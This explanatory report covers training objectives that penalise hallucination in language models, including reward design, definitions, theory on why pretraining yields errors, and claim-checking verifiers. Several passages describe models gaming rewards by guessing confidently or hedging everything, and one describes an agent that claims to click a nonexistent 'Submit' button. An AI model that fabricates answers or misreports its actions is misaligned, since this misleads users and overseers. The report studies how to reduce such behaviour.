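# Training objectives that penalise fabricated content in language models

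## What counts as a hallucination, and where in training can it be penalised?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and some of that text is fluent but false. Researchers call such false statements hallucinations, or fabrications. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report asking three chatbots what PGGB stands for. None answered "I don't know". GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" on the New York Stock Exchange, which does not fit the initials, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A diagram in the article gives the answer as the Production Guild of Great Britain.

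Developers try to train this behaviour out by penalising false statements. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to raise or lower a score, called the training objective, and a penalty is a term that worsens the score when the model states a falsehood. To write a penalty, a developer has to decide what counts as a falsehood and find a stage of training at which something can check for it. Both steps are harder than they look in the PGGB case.

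### The signal at each stage of training

Training begins with pretraining on a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss, which training reduces, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Pretraining text has no true/false labels, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out, so learning to predict a false sentence lowers the loss just as learning to predict a true one does. The paper also proves that some errors would follow even if the corpus contained no falsehoods.

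Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining but different text: prompts paired with good responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labellers. A developer can keep fabrications out of such answers and write "I don't know" into some of them. But the loss measures only how much probability the model gives to the written response. It doesn't evaluate answers the model generates, so it can't penalise false statements in them.

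In preference training, people or another model compare answers. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank outputs for 33,000 prompts, then used the rankings to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, that is high when people would probably like the answer. The language model then wrote answers to a further set of prompts, and reinforcement learning made the high-reward answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A shorter method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, does not use a reward model. Both methods penalise a fabrication only if it makes the answer look worse to whoever compares the answers. For example, a rater who has never heard of PGGB has little reason to mark down the fabricated expansion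 "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth".

Many current pipelines add a stage of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the model's answers. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on these methods, contrasts the "taste" that preference tuning teaches with the "judgment" that comes from training against a unit test or an exact-match check. The program, model or person that does the checking is called the verifier. A penalty is easy to add at this stage because the reward can include any number that a verifier can compute from an answer, including a negative number for a false statement.

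Both kinds of reinforcement learning usually carry one more term, the KL penalty. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) introduced it alongside a reward model to keep the language model from moving too far from its starting point. The objective then reads:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the unchanged starting model. The KL term is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under π to its probability under π_ref, averaged over the answers π now gives. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) sets β to 0.001 for the larger of its two models. At that value, an answer that has become a thousand times more probable incurs a penalty of about 0.007, compared with a reward of 1 for a good answer. The penalty can be larger for long answers, because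 an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens, and over hundreds of tokens the ratio can grow far beyond a thousand.

### Four things the word covers

According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), machine translation researchers first used "hallucination" for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document does not support, true or not, and later authors extended it to all fluent falsehoods. The field has not settled on one meaning. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% define it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors it also surveyed, 23 said that researchers should keep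 hallucination separate from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so.

In this report, a hallucination or fabrication is a plausible statement by a model that is false or not supported by its source. This broad definition deliberately covers several faults that need different detection methods during training.

An answer can contradict a source the user supplied. Liu and colleagues give the example of a summary that says a company exceeded analysts' revenue forecasts when the article says it missed them. The error can be detected from the prompt and the answer alone.

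A model can also add material that the source does not support. On tasks such as summarisation, where the output should contain only information from the input, Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 made up information at a rate of 41% and InstructGPT at 21%. When the user supplies no document, it is less clear what the answer should be checked against. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the training data, and counts any statement inconsistent with it as a hallucination, such as a description of a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. Searching a whole training corpus for every answer is impractical, so part of the test uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models were trained on it.

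Bang and colleagues treat falsehood about the world as a separate matter of factuality, and would exclude it from the definition of hallucination. Factuality can conflict with faithfulness to a source. Liu and colleagues imagine a prompt that contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might well call that reply a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators specify the reference world for every evaluation, the part of it that the model can view, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim is then labelled true, false or unknown, and an output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. Unknown claims do not count, but *Uncertainty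 Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, classes a claim as a fabrication if no available source can verify it.

Finally, the model's own behaviour can give grounds to doubt a statement. When OpenAI asked a chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats such incompatible answers as the mark of "confabulation", answering without sufficient knowledge. Kim and colleagues define confabulation differently. They rephrase the question, vary the instructions and change the sampling settings. If some version produces the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion", after the way people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. If every version produces a confident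 error, they call it a confabulation. About ten rephrasings give fairly stable labels, but an eleventh could still turn a confabulation into an illusion, though not the reverse.

Liu and colleagues want to exclude what they call incentive errors from their definition of hallucination. In these cases, a model may register its own uncertainty but answers confidently anyway because training rewarded confidence. However, their formal definition depends only on the claims in the output, so it cannot exclude these cases.

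### What a penalty can detect

What a penalty targets depends on what its verifier compares the output with. Contradictions of a supplied source are the easiest to check, because the source is already available. False claims about the world can be penalised only by comparing them with a substitute for the truth, such as a reference answer or a set of documents, and the choice of substitute changes which claims are penalised.

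Chen and colleagues set out to reduce unsupported content, but their reward penalises only contradictions. For each training prompt they store up to ten web pages. For each answer they retrieve the eight most relevant passages and have another model look for contradictions. The reward is 1 if it finds none and 0 if it finds any. The zero works as a penalty because their algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), scores each sampled answer against the others for the same prompt, so rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 become +1, +1, −1 and −1. An answer with an invented detail can still earn the full reward if the passages don't cover that detail. Their evaluation of long answers is stricter and requires the retrieved text to support each claim.

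This comparison does not use the model's internal grounds for doubt. The verifier receives one answer and some passages, with no information about how the same model would answer a second time. GRPO samples several answers per prompt, so a developer could score their disagreement, but this reward does not. A reward tied to truth can still make doubt useful indirectly. If it penalises wrong answers but not abstentions (declining to answer, for example with "I don't know"), a model scores better when it abstains instead of giving answers it is unsure of.

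### Hard cases

A lucky guess is true, so by most definitions it is not a hallucination. In OpenAI's example, a model with no information about someone's birthday answers "September 10", which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When it is right, Kim and colleagues' scheme would label it correct, and a verifier with the reference answer gives it full reward, so training makes the guess more likely. The verifier penalises the guess the other 364 times, which discourages blind guessing across many questions even though the verifier does not identify which answers are guesses. This deterrent is weaker on four-option multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess is right a quarter of the time.

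Fiction written on request contains many false statements, but it does not deceive the reader. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, separates creativity from hallucination on the grounds that creativity does not inherently violate accuracy. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the story supplies the reference world. A verifier that checks claims against the web does not make this distinction, and would mark many statements in a short story set in a real town as false. The practical solution is to select the training prompts. Chen and colleagues trained only on user requests whose responses contained checkable facts, and used another model to identify them. The share of requests this leaves outside the penalty depends on what people ask for. Of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected, 45.6% were classed as "generation", a category that includes stories, and 12.4% as open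 question answering.

The definitions differ more sharply on outdated facts. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo, Bang and colleagues call this a factual error and not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the training data. The broad definition above counts it as a hallucination because it is false. A verifier that reads current web pages would penalise the answer under either definition, although the model could not have learned from its training data that the 2024 Games in Paris had taken place. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, avoid this problem by choosing questions whose answers do not change for SimpleQA, a widely used test of 4,326 short factual questions. This makes the grading unambiguous but leaves time-sensitive questions untested.

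Graders disagree most about hedged falsehoods. SimpleQA marks an answer wrong if it contradicts the reference "even if the contradiction is hedged", and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) uses a grading prompt with the same rule. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, does not count a cautious answer as a hallucination. Kim and colleagues also exempt "I am not sure but maybe ...", which they group with "I don't know" as expressed uncertainty. Liu and colleagues exclude "X is likely true" from their definition unless the model commits to something falsifiable, such as a 70% probability.

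Both simple rules have an obvious defect when used in training. A rule that ignores hedges gives the model no reason to express doubt except by staying silent, while a rule that exempts hedged claims lets it avoid penalties by hedging everything. Grading the model's stated confidence does not by itself fix the second rule. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

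The last case comes from agents, models that act through software. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that must find and click a "Submit" button on a payment form, but the page has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent issues a click on a Submit button anyway and announces that it will complete the payment. They count this as a hallucination, and would also count a claim to have clicked a button that does not exist. Encyclopedias and training corpora don't record whether the click happened, so a penalty that relies on retrieved documents would miss the error. This may be the easiest of the five cases to penalise, because a verifier can check exactly what happened from the state of the page and a log of the agent's actions, provided the training run supplies both.

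### Outcomes and denominators

To penalise fabrication, a grader needs at least three outcomes. If it records only right and wrong, an abstention scores the same as a fabrication, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. SimpleQA therefore grades answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues also suggest giving a correct answer 1, no attempt 0 and a wrong answer a negative score. Used in training, these scores are the three-way reward of +1, 0 and −λ, where λ is the size of the penalty.

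Some answers are only partly correct. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 difficult questions, adds a fourth grade for them. When a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct and 28.0 is incorrect. The answer "25" is accurate but not precise enough, so it is graded partly correct. The benchmark's index gives it zero points, the same as an abstention.

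Even with the outcomes separated, the hallucination rate depends on the denominator. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 40 incorrectly and abstains on 10. It is wrong on 40% of all questions. Jackson and colleagues divide by the 50 questions that the model did not answer correctly, including abstentions, which gives 80%. Wei and colleagues report the share of attempted questions answered correctly, which implies a hallucination rate of 40 out of 90, or about 44%. The table also applies all three denominators to SimpleQA results that OpenAI published for two of its models in 2025.

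| Wrong answers as a share of | 50 right, 40 wrong, 10 abstained | gpt-5-thinking-mini (22 right, 26 wrong, 52 abstained) | o4-mini (24 right, 75 wrong, 1 abstained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all questions | 40% | 26% | 75% |
| questions attempted | 44% | 54% | 76% |
| questions not answered correctly | 80% | 33% | 99% |

If the imaginary model had faced the same questions as gpt-5-thinking-mini, it would look worse on the first and third measures and better on the second. The measures also respond to different kinds of improvement. If the imaginary model learned the answers to 20 of the 40 questions it got wrong, its rate over all questions would halve, to 20%, while its rate over questions not answered correctly would fall only from 80% to 67%. That last measure mostly reflects what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, so a model can score low on it and still give many wrong answers.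 Jackson and colleagues class Claude 4.5 Haiku's 26% as low, but with an accuracy of 16%, that works out at about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, more than the model answered correctly.

For long answers, researchers must also choose whether to measure hallucination per claim or per answer. If ten biographies each contain twenty claims, one of them false, the hallucination rate is 5% per claim and 100% per answer. Chen and colleagues compute their reward per answer but report their headline rate for long answers per claim. That rate is the share of all claims in the text that are false, which is one minus factual precision (the share of checkable claims that evidence supports).

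### Positing the errors

Kalai and colleagues avoid nearly all of these difficulties. They divide a set of plausible texts into errors, E, and valid texts, V, without specifying how to tell them apart. The error rate is then the probability that the model's output falls in E. For hallucinations, E would contain the plausible texts with one or more falsehoods, and V would include abstentions. They compare this with learning theory, where one can prove results about distinguishing dogs from cats without deciding how to label a photograph that contains both. This is reasonable for a proof, because a theorem that holds for any such division doesn't depend on how hard cases are classified, such as answers with several vague claims.

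Membership in E, the set of errors, is all or nothing, so a biography with one wrong date and an entirely invented biography both count as errors. The definition also ignores severity, although Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. Their scoring scheme, which they describe as "deliberately simple", makes no allowance for hedging, and a lucky guess belongs to V, the set of valid answers, just as a well-founded answer does. The theorem requires only that E exist, but a training run has to classify every sampled answer as inside or outside E, using something like eight retrieved passages and a second language model.

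## Why does ordinary training produce fabricated answers?

A penalty on false statements acts on a model shaped by earlier training, and every stage of that training can push the model towards fabrication. Pretraining does so even when every sentence in the corpus is true. Kalai and colleagues prove this using their division of plausible texts into errors, E, and valid texts, V. They argue that a model that generates few errors could also be used to detect errors well, but for some facts the training data make good detection impossible.

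### Generating text and classifying it

Kalai and colleagues show that a model errs when it fits its corpus in the way that pretraining encourages. They can't show that every model errs, because some don't. A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that recites random documents from an error-free corpus. A model that matches the true distribution of text exactly would also make none, though the exact match would take an impractical amount of data.

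They start from a classification test. Half of the items come from the same distribution as the pretraining text, which they assume contains only valid texts. The other half are random errors from E, each equally likely. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to classify a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as invalid otherwise. Theorem 1 then connects the test result to what the model generates:

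err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

On the left, err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error. On the right, err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of test items that the rule misclassifies. The term |V| / |E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the true distribution.

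The proof considers errors above the threshold and valid texts below it. The model generates each error above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|, but that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds more than twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the valid texts below the threshold carry, say, 30% of the probability in the true distribution, the model must also put 30% of its probability below the threshold, give or take δ. There are at most |V| such texts, and each gets at most 1/|E|, so they account for very little of that probability and the rest goes to errors.

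The inequality is nearly tight for a birthday that never appears in the training data. Only one of the 365 possible dates is correct. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the rule classifies all 365 as invalid. It misclassifies every valid item and no errors, so err_iiv is one half. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which matches the model's actual error rate of 364/365 to one decimal place.

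### What the theorem assumes

Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training data, which makes their conclusion harder to reach, since one would expect more errors from a model trained on falsehoods. The assumption that matters is that δ is small, which is a weak form of calibration. They expect this because if the model gives its high-probability texts, taken together, more probability than they have in the true distribution, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would lower the loss. δ equals the slope of the loss with respect to that factor, so a model that has settled at a minimum has a δ near zero, provided it is flexible enough to make this simple adjustment. A model can meet this condition with little knowledge, since one that gives every possible text the same probability also has a δ of zero.

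The lower bound does not force the always-abstaining model to make errors, because that model's δ is large. Say the true distribution gives a person's birthday 90% of the time and "I don't know" the other 10%. The model puts all of its probability on "I don't know", so δ is 0.9. The rule also misclassifies the true date, which makes up 45% of the test, so twice err_iiv is also 0.9. The two terms cancel, and the lower bound falls just below zero. Pretraining would never produce this model, though, because it gives zero probability to text that occurs in the true distribution, so its loss is infinite.

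OpenAI's 2025 preprint concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. As a trivial exception, it describes a system that answers questions using a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. The preprint also reproduces plots showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less well calibrated after reinforcement learning.

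A successful penalty should therefore increase δ. Kalai and colleagues accept this and write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". They mean calibration to the distribution of text, and a model can be poorly calibrated in this sense while still reporting its confidence accurately. For example, a model that abstains on every birthday it has not learned can still be right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

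### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues call facts like birthdays arbitrary because no pattern leads from the question to the answer, so knowing a thousand birthdays doesn't help with the next one. For these facts, they show that the hallucination rate after pretraining, over all questions, is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

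The predicted errors fall on birthdays that the corpus doesn't contain. The once-only birthdays, which the model has seen and could have memorised, serve only to estimate how many are missing. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a sample occur only once, the next item has roughly a one-in-five chance of being new. When a new birthday comes up, the model can only guess or abstain. Kalai and colleagues make this rigorous by noting that training can't depend on answers absent from the data, so they can treat those answers as if they were picked at random after training.

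The exact bound has correction terms that the 20% slogan leaves out. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2 / min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

where sr is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. The second term uses the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, here 364. With a once-seen share of 20%, 100 million examples and a δ of zero, the bound is 20 − 0.5 − 1.5, or 18%. With one million examples it is under 8%, because the third term alone takes off almost 12 points. So "at least 20%" is a fair summary only for a very large corpus.

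Kalai and colleagues also construct a model whose error rate nearly reaches the floor. It memorises every answer in the data, and on other questions it abstains as often as the true distribution does and otherwise guesses uniformly. It is perfectly calibrated, and with 100 million examples its error rate is at most about 20.1%. Although it sometimes abstains, it still guesses at other answers it doesn't know. Putting more "I don't know" into the pretraining text teaches a model how often people abstain, but not to abstain whenever it lacks the answer.

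This explanation fits real hallucinations well for facts that appear in training data either very often or only once. Country capitals appear very often, and models rarely get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues say that follow-up experiments largely corroborate the link between once-seen facts, calibration and hallucination. The explanation fits book and article references badly, since these usually appear in several places, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is how the network stores titles, because a plain database built from the same data would do better. For the many other facts that are only partly arbitrary, such as a person's birthplace, which their surname gives some information about, the bound is at best a rough guide.

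The bound also depends on what counts as an error. It extends a 2024 result by Kalai and Vempala, and *Innovation* (2026) explains that their framework counts a statement as true only if it belongs to the distribution of documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one.

### Fine-tuning: answers copied from unfamiliar examples

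Fine-tuning could in principle teach a model to abstain instead of guessing. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that what it teaches depends on the examples that lie beyond the model's knowledge. When a training question concerns something the model never learned, it is hard to train the model to link that question to its particular answer. Training can still lower the loss by making the model give the kind of answer that such questions usually have. Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess", and predict that the model will also guess this way when it gets unfamiliar questions after training.

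They tested the prediction on Llama 2 7B, a small open model. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, they measured unfamiliarity by how little probability the pretrained model gave to the correct letter. They then fine-tuned two copies on different training sets. In the first set, the correct letters were spread evenly over A to D. In the second, the familiar questions had the same even spread, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both copies did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first copy drifted towards an even spread over the four letters and the second towards half B and half C.

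Another experiment used TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, and measured how unfamiliar each question was by sampling 12 answers from the pretrained model and counting the wrong ones. The model was then finetuned on one of three training sets. The first gave the true answer to every question, and the resulting model increasingly gave false answers to unfamiliar questions. The second gave "I don't know" as the answer to unfamiliar questions, and the model learned to abstain on them. The third had just as many "I don't know" answers but assigned them regardless of familiarity, and the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. So which training questions are answered "I don't know" matters more than how many are, and which questions are unfamiliar differs from model to model.

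Kang and colleagues found the same effect in reinforcement learning, where the reward determines the best response when the model doesn't know the answer. They compared two reward functions that both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but differed in the reward for abstaining, which was −3 in the first and 0 in the second. On a four-option question, a blind guess earns −1.75 on average, which is more than the first function gives for abstaining but less than the second gives. On unfamiliar questions, models trained with the first function increasingly guessed, while those trained with the second increasingly abstained. Reward models also make blind guesses on unfamiliar inputs, which becomes a problem when a reward model acts as the verifier.

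### Fine-tuning on new facts

Another experiment found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar examples can also damage what the model already knew. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions about places, people and works. To sort the questions, they asked the pretrained model each one with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they took the model's top answer and 16 random samples. They labelled a question "unknown" if none of these answers was right. Then they varied the share of unknown questions in training sets of equal size.

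The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. While it had learned few of them, they did almost no harm, and removing them from the training set made little difference. The harm came with longer training. After 50 passes over a training set made up entirely of unknown facts, accuracy on test questions that the pretrained model had reliably answered was 55.8%, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear model to their results:

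accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (share of the set that is known and learned) − 8.3 · (share that is unknown and learned)

"Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?" (Gekhman et al., 2024) links fabricated answers to fine-tuning on facts the model did not already know. Accuracy on a closed-book question-answering test fell as the model learned more of these unknown examples and rose as it learned more known ones. A linear model based on the numbers of known and unknown examples learned explains 86% of the variance in test accuracy. The study used wrong answers as a proxy for hallucination, with no separate category for abstention. It suggests stopping training early or filtering out the unknown examples.

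*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect on newer models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with up to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other facts it already knew. The smallest model's accuracy on the test facts rose to 93% while it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. There was no such fall when the training set contained only known facts.

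Ordinary training may produce fabricated answers because the model learns to answer regardless of what it knows, runs out of room for facts, or overwrites old facts with similar new ones. To test these explanations, researchers trained a model on invented facts about invented places. When the places had plausible names such as "Bergadena", the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they had codes such as "Loc_fcfb42", even a million new facts caused almost no forgetting. This suggests that the mistakes come from interference between similar names rather than from a general habit of answering or a shortage of room.

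This is compatible with the findings of Kang and colleagues, who looked at questions the model could never answer, whereas Kaplan and colleagues looked at questions it used to answer correctly. The two faults need different remedies. Rewarding abstention makes sense for a fact the model never had, but if fine-tuning has damaged a fact, the model would learn to say "I don't know" to a question it could previously answer. Kaplan and colleagues instead add a term to the loss that keeps the model's token probabilities close to those of an earlier copy, much as the KL penalty does in RLHF. This cut the 15-point fall to about 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well. If the model doesn't need to learn new facts, developers can update only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text. The model then learned the question format and only 1% of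 the unknown facts, and its accuracy on held-out known facts was 93%.

### Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, get much of their skill from reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. If every training problem has a solution, a guess occasionally earns a reward but "I don't know" never does. The first reward function of Kang and colleagues created the same incentive, because it penalised abstaining as much as a wrong answer.

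In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) used reinforcement finetuning to train four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. They then gave the models questions with no answer, such as a word problem missing a crucial number, and instructed them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave that reply to 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Across the four models and three test sets, the refusal rate after training was below 10% in eleven of the twelve cases. The rate had seldom been high before training, so training mostly removed a tendency that was already weak.

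Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. After this training, the base model Qwen2.5-7B refused 81% of the same word problems, compared with 1% after ordinary training. It refused 94% of unanswerable factual questions, such as "where are all aliens located?", also compared with 1%. The smallest model hardly changed when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, and needed 30%. Accuracy on solvable mathematics mostly fell by 5 points or less, though the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems.

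The factual result is less reassuring than it looks because all of the factual questions in the evaluation were unanswerable, and all of the answerable questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to refuse factual questions in general would have scored just as well. In a manual check of the training data, about 13% of the supposedly unanswerable problems failed, some because they still had a solution. A problem with a missing number is also unanswerable for everyone, while a birthday may be missing only from one model's training data, so a model that recognises the missing number may not recognise that it doesn't know the birthday.

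### Do reasoning models fabricate more?

Shi and colleagues compared the same models before and after training. Evidence from widely used reasoning models is messier. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared two of these models with non-reasoning counterparts on six sets of questions that call for long answers. An automatic verifier split each answer into claims and checked them against web search results. GPT-4o also judged each reasoning model's answers against its counterpart's.

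| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Judge prefers it to its counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | – |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 | 68.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 | 55.0% |

Factual precision was 13 points lower for QwQ and 10 points lower for R1. QwQ gave more supported claims per answer, so part of its drop may come from saying more, but R1 gave fewer. The judge still preferred both reasoning models, which suggests that overall preference is an unreliable measure of truth.

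Chen and colleagues hypothesise that reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics and code neglected factuality. They compared finished models that differ in more than the reward, so the comparison can't isolate the reward's effect. Reasoning itself is probably not the cause. When the same team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason with a reward that included factual precision, its precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%. Reasoning also fixes errors that a model can work out for itself, though it can't recover a fact that was never in the data, such as a person's birthday. OpenAI's preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials, while R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

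Not all newer reasoning models show the R1 and QwQ pattern. OpenAI stated in 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, "especially when reasoning", which is the opposite of what the Meta team found. This is a developer's claim about its own product, but it suggests that the gap is avoidable.

Models' reluctance to abstain has lasted longer. In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues ran four reasoning models from 2025 on SimpleQA without telling them how wrong answers would count. The published scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of questions right and 28% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5 got 44% wrong and abstained on 7%, and Grok 4 got 47% wrong and abstained on 4%. Only Claude Opus 4.5 abstained often, on 33% of questions, with 30% wrong and 37% right. The test included no non-reasoning versions, so it can't show how much of the reluctance comes from reinforcement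 learning. Most standard benchmarks would reward the same guessing.

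## How can a training run tell that a statement is false?

A reward that penalises false statements needs a verifier to identify them. A training run can produce tens of thousands of answers, so the efficiency of a check matters nearly as much as its accuracy. Short answers are fairly easy to check, but most work on verifiers concerns biographies and explanations, which are much harder.

### Answer keys

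When a question has a known answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the stored one. This takes almost no computation, less than any other verifier. The program's typical mistake is to reject a correct answer that is worded differently, such as "NYC" for "New York City". *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem in a related task, comparing two systems' lists of the claims in a text and their verdicts on each claim. Agreement was 23.7% by exact matching and 71.6% when judged by a language model that allowed for paraphrase. The gap is probably smaller for names and dates, which people can write in fewer ways than a sentence. A language model can also compare short answers, but this takes one call per answer and introduces some grading errors of its own.

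An answer key covers only questions that somebody has already answered, and it contains only the final answers. A model that names the right city but invents an explanation for why that answer is right still gets the full reward.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Long answers mix true and false claims, often within a sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found both in 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT. Their method therefore splits each answer into short statements, each carrying one piece of information, and checks every statement against Wikipedia. The score, called factual precision, is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the prompts the model answered. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether Wikipedia supports a statement, that all statements matter equally, and that Wikipedia does not contradict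 itself. These assumptions hold reasonably well for biographies but not for debatable topics.

In the automated version, one language model splits the answer into statements, a search component fetches Wikipedia passages, and a second model uses them to judge each statement true or false. Without the passages, ChatGPT estimated the factual precision of its own biographies at 90%, while human checkers put it at 58%. With the passages, ChatGPT's estimate fell to 65%.

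The best automated versions' average score over many biographies came within 2 percentage points of the human score. Wrong verdicts in opposite directions cancel out in an average, so even random labelling would have come within 7.5 points for InstructGPT, whose true score was 42.5%. Such errors are a bigger problem for a reward than for a benchmark, because a reward applies to one answer at a time. The errors also don't always cancel. When ChatGPT did the checking, most of its mistakes were marking unsupported statements as supported.

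SAFE, a 2024 method, extends the approach beyond biographies. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, drops claims it classifies as irrelevant, and checks the rest with Google searches. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), which introduces a competing method, reports that SAFE extracts statements that don't need checking, such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE also split one description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place", so a single fact can count several times. The rewriting and relevance steps took 35 minutes per 100 claims when run one after another.

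VeriScore, the method of Song and colleagues, extracts only claims about events or states that an outside source could confirm. It reads each sentence together with its neighbours to replace pronouns such as "he" with names, then uses each claim as a Google query. A language model compares the claim with up to ten search results. Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure of factuality, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

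### Unsupported claims and false claims

A claim without support in the search results may still be true. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with the search results for each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the other 42%. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". In this sample, a penalty on unsupported claims would fall on 144 claims, of which the evidence contradicted only nine. One inconclusive claim said that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers.

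The other 135 claims were not necessarily true. The penalty therefore teaches a model to state what search snippets confirm, which favours well-documented facts over obscure ones and simple statements over explanations. For example, a claim that one event "solidified" someone's reputation is hard to confirm even if web pages describe both the event and the reputation.

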